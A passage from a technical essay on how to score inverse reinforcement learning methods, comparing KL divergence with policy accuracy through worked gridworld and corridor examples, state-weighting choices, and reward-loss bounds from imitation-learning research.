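KL penalises overconfidence far more heavily than underconfidence. A policy that takes the first action 51% of the time in every state also has an accuracy of 100%, and its mean KL is only 0.12, although it captures almost nothing about the strength of the expert's preferences. The KL of a policy that chooses uniformly at random cannot exceed ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Ranking by KL therefore tends to favour a less confident method over a more confident one when both order the actions correctly, and the evaluator should check whether the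 top-ranked method does much better than random choice.

### Missing secondary actions

A recovered policy can also match the expert's most likely action but give almost no probability to another action the expert often takes. With only two actions this looks the same as overconfidence, but with three or more it can be a separate error. Suppose the driver approaching an obstacle brakes 55% of the time, swerves 44% and accelerates 1%, while the recovered policy brakes 55% of the time, swerves 0.1% and accelerates 44.9%. The most likely action and its probability both match, but the KL divergence is 2.64.

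Rescaling doesn't help here because the recovered Q-values rank accelerating above swerving, so no positive temperature gives a lower KL than choosing at random (0.36). Rescaling is therefore a useful way to tell the two errors apart. If it removes most of the divergence, the method has probably exaggerated the expert's preferences, and if it doesn't, the recovered reward has probably ranked some of the alternatives wrongly.

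The recovered reward is much less trustworthy in this case, because the driver's probabilities imply that swerving is 3.78τ better than accelerating. The linear reward in Chang and colleagues' intensive-care study has a similar fault, because the policy derived from it never prescribed vasopressors.

If the recovered policy favours the wrong action in a state where the expert's preference is strong, both measures show the error. In the three-state example, such an error in the 90/10 state would lower accuracy by 33 percentage points and raise the mean KL by at least 0.12.

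### Evidence from simulations

No simulated IRL study appears to report both policy accuracy and KL divergence for the same recovered policies, so there is no known simulation in which the two measures rank IRL methods in opposite orders. The three-state example proves that such a reversal can happen, but how often it happens in practice is unknown.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) recovers a reward on a 16-by-16 gridworld with five actions. The recovered reward has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, and the resulting policy matches the true optimal action in 94% of states. About 15 of the 256 states are therefore mismatched, and without the Q-value gaps in those states, we can't tell whether the mismatches are near ties or real errors.

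*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between each method's policy and a reference policy from the ValueWalk method. Changing the favourite action requires a distance of at least Δ/2, so if the mean distance is t, clear disagreements occur in at most 2t/Δ of the weighted states. This bound would apply to disagreements with the reference policy, which may differ from the expert's.

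A study outside IRL comes closer to reporting both measures. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids of five sizes and six obstacle densities. They measured the share of its actions that were optimal and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its actions and the optimal policy. As the grids became larger or more cluttered, the share fell and the divergence rose, so ranking the grids by either measure gave the same order.

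That agreement is weak evidence about IRL. The reference policy splits all its probability evenly among the optimal actions, so it has no near ties such as 51/49. The comparison is also between easier and harder grids, and one would expect every measure of performance to be worse on the harder ones. The bounded divergence is probably not the main reason for the agreement, since in the three-state example it is still far lower for B (0.00007) than for A (0.13).

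Arghal and colleagues estimated the model's action probabilities by counting how often it took each action over repeated runs. They did not use its token probabilities because the probability that the model assigns to its chosen action approaches 1 once it has finished reasoning. Using them would have made the agent look like policy A, nearly certain at every step.

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) does report a reversal, but between a different pair of measures. The study simulates a search-and-rescue team of a medic and an explorer, and infers each one's reward from 16 trajectories. It compares the recovered and true policies by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their action probabilities, and by feature difference, which adds up the differences in how often the agents search, evacuate victims and so on. The rows differ in what the method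 assumes about the other team member.

| Assumed reward of the teammate | Medic: feature difference | Medic: divergence | Explorer: feature difference | Explorer: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 4.52 | 0.13 | 3.06 | 0.02 |
| Inferred, with the true reward among the candidates | 7.53 | 0.10 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| Inferred, without it | 4.50 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 0.04 |

For the explorer, the two measures rank the three recovered rewards in opposite orders. But a policy planned with the explorer's true reward has a feature difference of 2.25 in the same test, purely because the trajectories are random. Two of the three recovered rewards therefore score better than the true one, and their order is probably noise. The medic's figures are harder to dismiss as noise, because 7.53 is well above both 4.5 and the 2.38 that the medic's true reward scores. The paper doesn't test whether the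 differences are statistically significant.

The sailing results give some indirect evidence for trusting KL divergence when two methods have similar policy accuracy. GIRL and one version of Policy Matching matched the expert's actions about equally often, but only GIRL, which in effect minimises KL from the expert's observed action frequencies, sailed as well as the expert. However, the paper doesn't report the final KL of either policy, so GIRL's advantage might have another cause, such as Policy Matching getting stuck in a poor solution.

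The clearest published disagreement between the two measures comes from Kim and colleagues' road-crossing task, which uses recorded human behaviour. Standard AIRL was far more accurate than random guessing, but its average negative log-probability was 15.67, compared with 1.61 for random guessing. The randomness of the pedestrians' own choices adds the same amount to both figures, so subtracting one from the other gives the difference in KL divergence. By that measure, random guessing is about 14 nats closer to the pedestrians than AIRL is.

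We can also estimate how overconfident the AIRL policy was. If a prediction counts as correct when the pedestrian takes the policy's most probable action, the policy gave each correctly predicted action a probability of at least 20%. The correct predictions, 54.9% of the total, therefore contributed at most 1.61 nats each. The other 45.1% of actions must then have averaged about 33 nats or more, equivalent to a typical probability below one in a hundred trillion. Rescaling the policy's Q-values would show whether it had only exaggerated the pedestrians' preferences or had also ranked their less common actions wrongly.

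## Whether the expert's randomness says anything about preferences

A walker who goes up from the start square 73% of the time may have a mild preference for gravel, or may have a strong one and often slip. In both cases, KL divergence compares the recovered policy with the same 73%. If the walker is soft-optimal, the percentage is evidence about preferences, because the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q-values divided by τ. With τ = 1 and odds of 73 to 27, going up is worth about 1 more than going right. If the walker is slipping, the percentage reflects poor balance, and a method can lower its KL by fitting the slips as if they were preferences.

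### Why an expert might choose by softmax

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a branch of econometrics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. In the economists' version, the walker chooses without randomness, but each action has an extra reward that the walker can see and the observer can't. On some days, for example, the walker has boots on and doesn't mind the mud. The walker goes right whenever these hidden rewards favour right by more than 1. If the hidden rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choices the observer sees follow the softmax probabilities exactly, and the spread of the hidden rewards acts as the temperature.

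IRL researchers usually obtain the same formula by assuming that the expert values randomness itself, which they model as an entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, although Pitis has since derived the bonus from conditions on an agent's choices. Rawat and Rust also describe a third explanation, by Matějka and McKay, in which finding out how good each option is takes effort. That model covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences of choices would require tracking what the person has learned so far.

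All three explanations support scoring by KL, because in each the odds of choosing one action over another depend on how much better it is. But they don't all imply that the recovered policy should copy the expert's probabilities. Suppose hidden rewards affect only the first step of the walk. The walker sees them and averages −1.69. A copy that can't see them averages −2.27 if it goes up 73% of the time and −2 if it always goes up. Matching the expert's probabilities is then good evidence that the recovered reward is right, even though a policy that samples from them does worse than one that always goes up.

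### Exploration, habit and error

Learning agents often explore with an ε-greedy rule, which takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With ε = 0.1, the walker takes the better action 90% of the time in every square, even though that action is better by 1 at the start and by 2 on the gravel and in the mud.

A soft planner with the true reward and τ = 1 takes the better action 73% of the time at the start and 88% in the other two squares, which gives a mean KL of 0.031. A false reward that puts the better action ahead by ln 9 = 2.20 in every square gives a KL of zero. The false reward therefore scores better than the true one on KL, while both have a policy accuracy of 100%.

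In a simulated study, the researcher knows how the expert chose its actions and can easily exclude its exploration from the comparison. The researcher can plan softly with both the true and the recovered reward, then compare the two resulting policies.

Observing a real expert's choices at different stakes helps explain their randomness. If the walker goes right less often when the mud gets deeper, the randomness depends on value. If the split stays at 90 to 10, exploration or slipping is more likely. Behaviour in one setting can't distinguish these explanations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn, from a single dataset, both the reward and how the person chooses.

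### Errors of scale

Even with a soft-optimal expert, KL penalises a recovered reward that is right except for its scale. Take a single choice between two actions whose true Q-values differ by 1 and whose recovered Q-values differ by 3, with τ = 1. The true policy takes the better action 73.1% of the time and the recovered policy 95.3%, so

KL = 0.731 ln(0.731/0.953) + 0.269 ln(0.269/0.047) = 0.27

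The first recovered reward has a policy accuracy of 100%. A second recovered reward gives a difference of −0.5, so it favours the wrong action and has an accuracy of 0%. Its KL divergence is 0.26, slightly lower than the first reward's, because its difference is off by 1.5 instead of 2.

The evaluator can refit the temperature before scoring, by choosing the τ̂ for the recovered policy that minimises KL. For the first reward, τ̂ = 3 brings the KL down to zero. For the second, no positive temperature does better than a coin toss, which has a KL of 0.11. Refitting therefore reverses the ranking. (If the planner uses the soft Bellman equation, the evaluator should rescale the reward and plan again.)

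*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reports a theoretical result that an IRL method can assume any wrong temperature and still learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly, provided its other assumptions hold.

Refitting hides errors in the reward's scale, which matter when, for instance, someone adds another reward to the recovered one. If the first action gets a penalty of 2, the expert switches to the second, because the true difference is only 1, but a planner using the recovered difference of 3 still takes the first. The evaluator should therefore report the KL before and after refitting, along with τ̂.

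A single temperature also can't correct for experts who differ in how careful they are. Suppose a dataset pools equal amounts of data from two people with the same preferences, one with τ = 4 and the other with τ = 0.5. The better action's value is higher by 1 in one state and by 4 in another. The pooled log-odds are 0.95 and 1.86, so the preference in the second state looks about twice as strong as in the first, when it is four times as strong.

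*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) fits a separate precision βᵢ (the inverse of the temperature τ) and a separate reward error εᵢ for each person, alongside shared reward weights θ. The choices depend only on the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so many combinations fit equally well. A product of 3 could come from a precise person with no error (β = 3, θ = 1, ε = 0) or a less precise person whose error inflates the reward weight (β = 1, θ = 1, ε = 2). An evaluator who refits τ attributes the whole difference in scale to precision, whether or not that is correct.

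Refitting separately in every state would allow too much adjustment. With two actions per state, any recovered reward that ranked them correctly would have a KL of zero. Each mismatch would add exactly the minimum KL for changing the top action, which rises with the strength of the preference. The measure would then be policy accuracy with mismatches weighted by that strength.

### Which errors in value KL detects

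A short derivation shows how KL depends on errors in the Q-values. Let e(a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a) be the error for each action, and let both policies use the same τ. The recovered policy is then proportional to π(a|s) exp(e(a)/τ). Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(s) = ln Σₐ π(a|s) exp(e(a)/τ) − Σₐ π(a|s) e(a)/τ

Adding the same amount to every error changes nothing, so we can subtract the average error first, which makes the second sum zero. For errors much smaller than τ, exp(x) is about 1 + x + x²/2. The x term averages to zero, and ln(1 + y) is about y when y is small. This leaves

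KL(s) ≈ Var_π(Q̂ − Q)/(2τ²)

Var_π is the variance of the errors, with each action weighted by the expert's probability of choosing it. For the reward with a mud penalty of 0.4, the two errors at the start square differ by 0.6, so the variance is 0.731 × 0.269 × 0.6² = 0.071. The approximation gives 0.035, and the exact KL is 0.038. For the difference of 3 that should have been 1, the approximation gives 0.39 instead of 0.27, because the error is too large for it to be accurate. Hoeffding's lemma implies that KL never exceeds (largest error − smallest error)²/(8τ²), however large the errors are.

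If only one action's value is wrong, and the expert takes that action with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared error. Moderate errors on actions that the expert rarely takes therefore barely increase KL. The table gives exact values.

| How often the expert takes the action | Value τ too low | Value τ too high | Value 5τ too low | Value 5τ too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
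| 10% | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 0.13 |

For rare actions, KL penalises overvaluing much more than undervaluing, because a large overestimate can make the recovered policy take the action often. But if the action is bad enough, even a large overestimate barely raises the KL. Suppose stepping off a cliff is worse than the alternative by 20τ, but only by 10τ under the recovered reward. The recovered policy still steps off less than once in 20,000 visits, and the KL is 0.00005.

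One defence of KL is that the expert's choices contain almost no information about such actions, so it is unfair to expect a method to value them accurately. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but someone who plans to use the reward where the safe action is unavailable still needs to know about the error.

### An expert who is still learning

An expert's choices can also look random because the expert doesn't yet know which actions are best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose observer guesses such an agent's reward at every step, score the guesses in three ways, from weakest to strongest:

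- Best-response distance is the true reward that the observer would lose by always taking the best action under its current guess.
- KL divergence compares the soft policies of the guessed and true rewards. They use reverse KL.
- The norm-based measures compare the reward numbers themselves, for example by the largest error for any action.

Best-response distance measures regret, so it differs from policy accuracy. If an agent alternates between two equally good actions and the observer always copies the agent's last action, the observer never matches the agent's next action but has no regret.

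The table shows whether the observer's average error per step can be made to shrink to zero.

| Measure | No-regret agent | Agent that becomes soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | yes | conjectured |
| KL divergence | impossible | conjectured |
| Largest reward error | impossible | yes |

The no-regret agent may settle on one action and reveal nothing about how much worse the others are, but the observer can still copy it. With several states, copying the agent's last action in each one loses at most the agent's regret plus 1 for each state. The observer can therefore count on learning only the best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that this may not be very useful in practice, because one may want a reward that also works in a different environment.

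The early mistakes of the agent that becomes soft-optimal distort the action frequencies from which the observer estimates the reward, but the distortion can be small. Suppose there are two actions, τ = 1, and the agent's total error in its own reward estimates grows as the square root of time. After 10,000 steps, the proof then limits this distortion to 0.005 in any action's probability, a tenth of the limit on sampling error at 95% confidence.

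These errors in probability cause errors in reward, and the limit on the reward error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. If that probability is 1%, an error of 0.001 in the probabilities allows a reward error of up to 0.2τ. The guarantee also applies only once the agent has tried every action.

They prove the result for the strictest measure and only conjecture it for the other two, but the proved result already establishes much of what they conjecture. If no reward is off by more than x, the observer loses at most 2x per step, and by Hoeffding's lemma the KL is at most x²/(2τ²). A bound that covers the early steps and doesn't get worse as some actions become rare is still unproved. They conjecture that the total KL over T steps can be kept to the order of √T.

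They also state that if the total KL stays below some amount K, the total reward lost is at most a constant multiple of K. Their proof supports only a weaker limit. It applies the single-step bound described earlier to the average KL, K/T. With m actions and small errors, the result is approximately

reward lost ≤ mτ√(2TK)

A further step in the proof, which replaces a sequence of guesses with a single one, can multiply this limit by m. Even without that step, the limit is about 2,800 for two actions, τ = 1 and a total KL of 100 over 10,000 steps. The observer can lose that much if the actions differ in value by 0.28 and it always picks the worse one. It then loses 0.28 per step, while the KL can be as low as about 0.01 per step.

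For a fixed reward with two actions, the loss is at most about 8τ²/g times K, where g is the difference in value between the actions. This multiplier grows as g shrinks, from 28 in this example to 800 if g is 0.01. So if the total KL grew as √T, the worst-case loss over all rewards could grow as T^(3/4). The average loss per step would still shrink to zero, but more slowly than the paper's statement implies.

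### When the model of the human is wrong

An IRL method can also assume the wrong link between a person's reward and their choices. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much this mistake affects the recovered reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their KL divergence compares what the person does with what the assumed model predicts from the person's true reward. It therefore measures the error in the model of the person, whereas the KL used for scoring measures the error that remains after fitting.

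Their first result is that, when actions are continuous, the fitted reward can be badly wrong even if the person's KL divergence from the assumed model is arbitrarily small. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The person follows the soft-optimal model except when θ is almost zero, when they overrate a tiny interval of actions by a factor of a billion. If the only recorded action is 1 and it falls in that interval, the method infers that θ is about 1 when it is really about 0.

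The KL stays small because the person rarely chooses from such a narrow interval, even though it is the most likely interval of its width. If the interval contains 0.1% of the person's choices, the KL is about 0.02. Hong and colleagues consider the example contrived, and a larger dataset would be unlikely to consist only of such actions. The example also depends on continuous actions. With m separate actions, the person takes the most probable one at least 1/m of the time, so greatly overrating it would produce a large KL.

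Their second result is positive and applies when the log-probability of every action curves downwards in the reward parameters by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL

The KL here is taken from the person to the model and averaged over the states the person visits. With unlimited data, the assumed model's average log-probability is highest at the fitted parameters, and at the true parameters it is lower by at most the KL. Because of the curvature, it is also lower by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two sets of parameters, so that squared distance is at most 2/c times the KL.

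The limit applies to the squared error, so cutting the error to a tenth may require cutting the KL to a hundredth. Suppose the true Q-values differ by 1, but habit makes the person choose as if they differed by 1.2. The KL between the two choice distributions is only 0.004, but the method overestimates the preference by 20%.

For a soft choice between two actions, where the parameter is the difference in value and τ = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p). If the difference can be as large as 3, c is 0.045 and the factor 2/c is 44. If it can be as large as 5, the factor is about 300, so the guarantee is weak for nearly deterministic experts. The condition can also fail entirely, as in Hong and colleagues' example of a three-by-three grid where going up is best when the reward parameter is low or high but not in between.

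They then tested whether reward error rises with KL in practice. In three gridworlds, the method had to infer the reward at a goal from a simulated person who either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In a lunar-landing game, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters or hadn't finished training. Reward error rose with KL in all these tests, with no sudden jumps.

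For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate them. Many players crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation policy, both the KL and the reward error fell. The results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown reward parameter. In the human test, the researchers also moved the model directly towards the right answer, whereas a real attempt to improve a model of human behaviour could fix one error and introduce another.

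Skalse and Abate object to the positive result for three reasons. It assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false. It does not establish how often the curvature condition holds. It measures the distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny even when the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use the STARC distance, which ignores scale and shaping. No continuous model of behaviour, including both kinds of soft-optimal policy, guarantees that similar policies come from rewards that are similar by this measure.

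Suppose the expert chooses between two actions, and one reward favours the first by 0.01 while another favours the second by 0.01. With τ = 1, the soft policies take the first action 50.25% and 49.75% of the time, and the KL is 0.00005. The parameters differ by only 0.02, but the STARC distance is 1, the maximum, because a greedy planner would choose a different action under each reward. If the scale is meaningful, the expert hardly cares which action it takes under either reward, and the disagreement is harmless. The disagreement matters if someone plans to optimise the reward at a much larger scale. This problem arises when the expert is nearly indifferent everywhere, so it is much less of a worry when the expert clearly prefers some actions.

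Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition dynamics can lead to a badly wrong reward. Hong and colleagues prove that the KL goes to zero as the error in the discount factor does, which seems to contradict this. The results differ partly because Hong and colleagues cap the size of the rewards. Without a cap, a reward could add 990 for entering the mud and subtract 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99 the two cancel exactly, but with 0.98 going through the mud is worth an extra 10. The cap limits this effect, but their bound is still very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a KL of 200 nats.

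## Which states the average covers and how the policy is run

Policy accuracy and KL divergence are both averages over states, and the weights can change which of two recovered policies scores better. Most of the examples so far weighted all states equally. An evaluator can instead weight each state by how often the expert visits it (expert-visited weighting) or by how often the recovered policy does (learner-visited weighting). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines this visit frequency for any policy as its probability of being in each state, averaged over the steps of a task.

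### Three weightings

The soft walker with τ = 1 alternates between the start and either the gravel or the mud, so half of its steps begin at the start. From the start it goes up to the gravel 73% of the time, so 37% of all steps begin on the gravel and 13% in the mud.

The table scores three recovered policies against this expert. One makes a mistake in the mud, where it steps home 45% of the time instead of 88%. Another makes a mistake at the start, where it goes up 48% of the time instead of 73%. The last makes both mistakes.

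| Mistake | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, expert-visited | Accuracy, learner-visited | KL, equal weights | KL, expert-visited | KL, learner-visited | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the mud | 67% | 87% | 87% | 0.136 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.39 |
| At the start | 67% | 50% | 50% | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.29 |
| Both | 33% | 37% | 24% | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.175 | 1.28 |

With equal weights, the two single mistakes give the same accuracy, but the mistake in the mud gives a higher KL. With expert-visited weights, the mistake at the start gives lower accuracy and higher KL, because the expert is rarely in the mud. The mistake in the mud still loses more reward, 2 for turning back compared with 1 for choosing the muddy route. Expert-visited weighting therefore accounts for how often the expert visits the state where a mistake occurs, but not for how much reward the mistake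 loses.

In the last row, the two mistakes together cause a loss of 1.28, almost twice the sum of their separate losses, because a walker who goes right more often also reaches the mud more often and makes the second mistake there. Expert-visited KL is the sum of the two separate figures, since the expert's visits don't depend on the recovered policy. Learner-visited KL rises by more than that.

Equal weighting suits someone who wants the reward to be right everywhere, perhaps because the task may later start from a different state. But the score then depends on how the designer divided the world into states. If we split the mud into eight puddles with the same mistake in each, accuracy for the first policy falls from 67% to 20%, even though the walker behaves the same way.

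Weighting states by how often the learner visits them comes closest to measuring what happens when someone runs the recovered policy, but it requires the expert's choices in states the expert may never enter. These choices are available in a simulated study, but researchers have to ask a human expert for them. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, does this by running the learner, asking the expert what to do in each state the learner reached, and retraining on the combined data.

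Scores averaged over the states the learner visits are also harder to compare between methods, because each method's average covers different states. For example, a policy that enters a dead end with only one available action will agree with the expert for the rest of the run.

### From single steps to whole trajectories

Expert-visited weighting has a special relation to KL divergence. The probability of a whole trajectory under π is

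P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

Here P(s₁) is the probability of the starting state, and the other P terms are the transition dynamics. The formula for π̂ has the same P terms, so they cancel when we divide one by the other:

ln[probability under π / probability under π̂] = Σₜ ln[π(aₜ|sₜ)/π̂(aₜ|sₜ)]

Averaging over the expert's trajectories turns each term on the right into the per-state KL, averaged over the states that the expert reaches at step t. This is the chain rule:

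trajectory KL = Σₜ E[KL(sₜ)]

For a task of T steps, trajectory KL is therefore T times the expert-visited mean KL. The soft walker takes 2.27 steps on average, so the policy with the mistake at the start has a trajectory KL of 2.27 × 0.068 = 0.15.

The P terms cancel only if both policies act in the same environment. If the recovered policy runs under different dynamics, these terms add to the divergence.

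The relation does not hold when all states are weighted equally. Suppose a task has 100 states and 100 steps, and the equally weighted mean KL is 0.001. A single state with a KL of 0.1 could account for all of it. If the expert were in that state at every step, the trajectory KL would be 10, but if the expert never visited it, the trajectory KL would be zero.

Forward KL averaged over the states the recovered policy visits is a useful diagnostic, but it doesn't equal the trajectory KL in either direction. Swapping the policies in the derivation gives the reverse trajectory KL, which is the sum of *reverse* per-state KLs along the recovered policy's path.

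### A corridor where every mistake is fatal

A walker has to cross a corridor in 100 steps, choosing between two actions at each step. The expert always takes the correct action, and the wrong one is fatal. Policy C matches the expert exactly except at one step, where it gives the correct action a probability of 0.01. Policy D gives the correct action a probability of 0.955 at every step, and policy E gives it 0.51.

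For a deterministic expert, the KL at each step is −ln π̂(a\*|s). C's total is −ln 0.01 = 4.61 and D's is −100 ln 0.955 = 4.60, so both average about 0.046 per step.

| Policy | Mean KL | Policy accuracy | Success when sampled | Success when greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.046 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| D | 0.046 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| E | 0.67 | 100% | practically 0% | 100% |

When the walker samples its actions, it succeeds only if it takes the right one 100 times in a row. The probability of that is the product of the 100 action probabilities, which equals exp(−trajectory KL). KL therefore predicts the success rate exactly, and C and D, which have the same KL, perform equally badly. Accuracy does not predict the success rate, since E has perfect accuracy but can still fail.

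When the walker acts greedily, KL is misleading. C's KL score is no worse than D's and much better than E's, but C always dies at its one bad step, while D and E always get through. Accuracy ranks the three correctly, although it still gives C 99% when C never succeeds.

The metric therefore has to match how the policy will run. The evaluator should measure accuracy along the expert's path for a greedy policy and KL along that path for a sampled one. Alternatively, the evaluator can compute KL for the policy as it will run. The greedy version of D has a KL of zero and the greedy version of C has an infinite KL, which agrees with their success rates.

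Many users run a policy between these extremes by sampling at a lower temperature than the one used for scoring. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two actions. D then gives the right action a probability of 0.998 at every step and succeeds 80% of the time. C's success rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. The two policies had the same KL at the original temperature, so an evaluator should compute KL at the temperature the user intends to use.

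Long tasks also need much lower KL than short ones. A policy that samples its actions needs a mean KL of about 0.0001 to cross the corridor 99% of the time, which means giving the right action a probability of 0.9999 at every step.

### How much reward an error can lose

Few tasks are as unforgiving as the corridor, so it is useful to know how much reward a given score could cost at worst. Ross and colleagues restate a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let ε be the average probability, over the states that the expert visits, that the learner takes a different action. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

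extra cost ≤ T²ε

The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and after a mistake it may enter unfamiliar states and incur the maximum loss at each step for up to T steps. If the expert is deterministic and the recovered policy is greedy, ε is 1 minus the policy accuracy on expert-visited states. Over 100 steps, an accuracy of 99% then guarantees nothing, because the bound T²ε is 100, which is the largest possible loss. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the accuracy must be at least 99.99%.

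No better bound of this kind is possible without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Suppose the program is wrong 0.1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item. If it is always given the correct one, we would expect 0.1 mistakes over 100 items. If it has to use its own previous prediction instead, the expected number is up to 4.7 by their formula.

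The bound improves if the evaluator measures ε in the states that the learner visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

extra cost ≤ uTε

In the corridor, u is as large as T, so this bound is no improvement. But a driver who drifts within a lane can usually steer back, so u might be 3. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the learner can then lose at most 3 instead of 100. Measuring accuracy on the states the learner visits is therefore worth the extra effort mainly in tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

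For KL, a bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, applied to whole trajectories. No set of trajectories can differ in probability between the two policies by more than √(trajectory KL/2). If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total is between 0 and T, so

reward lost ≤ T √(trajectory KL/2)

The expert can be deterministic or stochastic and need not be optimal. Both policies must act in the same environment and sample actions from the probabilities used in the evaluation. The bound is useless once the trajectory KL reaches 2. To guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the maximum over 100 steps, the mean KL per step must be at most 0.0002.

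### Counting trajectories instead of steps

The quadratic bound is loose partly because the average error rate doesn't show which trajectories contain the errors. If conditions in the corridor vary between crossings, a greedy policy with a 1% error rate along the expert's path could be wrong at all 100 steps in 1% of crossings and die only in those. It could also be wrong at one step in every crossing and die every time.

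Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, avoid this problem by working with whole trajectories. They let R be the largest possible total reward, with a minimum of zero, and show that

reward lost ≤ R × probability that the two policies disagree anywhere on a trajectory

When the expert is deterministic, this probability is the same whether the evaluator follows the expert's path or the recovered policy's. Until the first disagreement, the two policies choose the same actions, so they have the same chance of reaching each state. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know what the expert would do in unfamiliar states.

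For greedy policies, the share of expert trajectories with at least one mismatch could therefore be reported alongside policy accuracy. In the corridor, this share is 100% for C and 0% for D, even though their accuracies differ by only one percentage point.

When a policy's actions are sampled, the probability that it never disagrees with a deterministic expert is at least exp(−trajectory KL), because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. The loss is therefore at most R(1 − exp(−trajectory KL)), which is much tighter than the Pinsker bound when KL is small.

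Foster and colleagues' main result uses the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions, H². For a deterministic expert,

reward lost ≤ 4R × H²

This bound can be useful even when KL is infinite. Suppose the recovered policy matches the expert except in one state, which the expert reaches in one trajectory out of 1,000, and the recovered policy never takes the expert's action there. The trajectory KL is infinite, but H² is 0.002, so the loss is at most 0.8% of R.

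The next table compares the bounds for a policy that takes the right action with probability 0.9999 at every step of the corridor and earns a reward of 1 for each step it completes. The policy's actual expected loss is 0.50.

| What the evaluator measures | Bound on lost reward | Expert | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in expert-visited states | T²ε | deterministic | 1.0 |
| Trajectory KL, using Pinsker | T√(KL/2) | any | 7.1 |
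| Trajectory KL, using the probability of no disagreement | R(1 − exp(−KL)) | deterministic | 1.0 |
| Squared Hellinger distance between trajectories | 4R × H² | deterministic | 4.0 |

The quadratic bound does well here because one mistake can lose all the remaining reward. It does much worse when the reward comes only at the end of the task. If the walker earns 1 for reaching the end and nothing on the way, R is 1, and the Hellinger bound falls to 0.04. The number of steps no longer appears in the Hellinger bound, although more steps may still increase H².

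Foster and colleagues also show that when a learner fits its policy by maximising the log-probability of the expert's actions, H² falls in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories, provided the class of policies contains the expert's. For policies that use the same parameters at every step, the resulting guarantee on lost reward is better by a factor of about T than the standard one for fitting by counting mismatches. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of available reward lost didn't grow with the length of the task. These results concern behaviour cloning, but the Hellinger bound applies to any recovered policy, including one planned with an inferred reward.

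The guarantee is weaker when the expert's policy is stochastic. Its main term becomes √(6σ²H²), where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its expected reward. If R is 100, σ is 50 and H² is 0.01, this term is about 12, compared with a bound of 4 for a deterministic expert. The bound also shrinks more slowly as data increases, which Foster and colleagues prove is unavoidable in general. A soft-optimal expert that is nearly indifferent between actions of almost equal value has a small σ, so its randomness weakens the guarantee only slightly.

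All these bounds can greatly overstate the loss, because they allow for any reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that if the true reward belongs to the family the method searches, the evaluator can bound the loss directly from the features. Suppose an expert always takes the left of two identical paths and the recovered policy always takes the right. KL is infinite and the policies disagree on every trajectory, but both take the same number of steps and cross the same amount of mud. If the reward depends only on steps and mud, the loss is zero.

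### Two tests on robot policies

No IRL study seems to have tested how well action errors in states the expert visited predict success, but two studies from 2026 have tested this for robots that learn by imitation.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to make a small robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He used between 12 and 200 demonstrations for training and held out another 25. He measured a policy's error as the average difference between predicted and demonstrated joint commands on the held-out demonstrations. For 82 trained policies, he compared this error with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

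Within each kind of policy, those with lower error tended to succeed more often. The rank correlations between error and success rate ranged from −0.23 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher success rate. But differences in the number of training demonstrations alone would produce correlations at least as strong. Among policies of the same kind trained on the same number of demonstrations, error didn't predict success.

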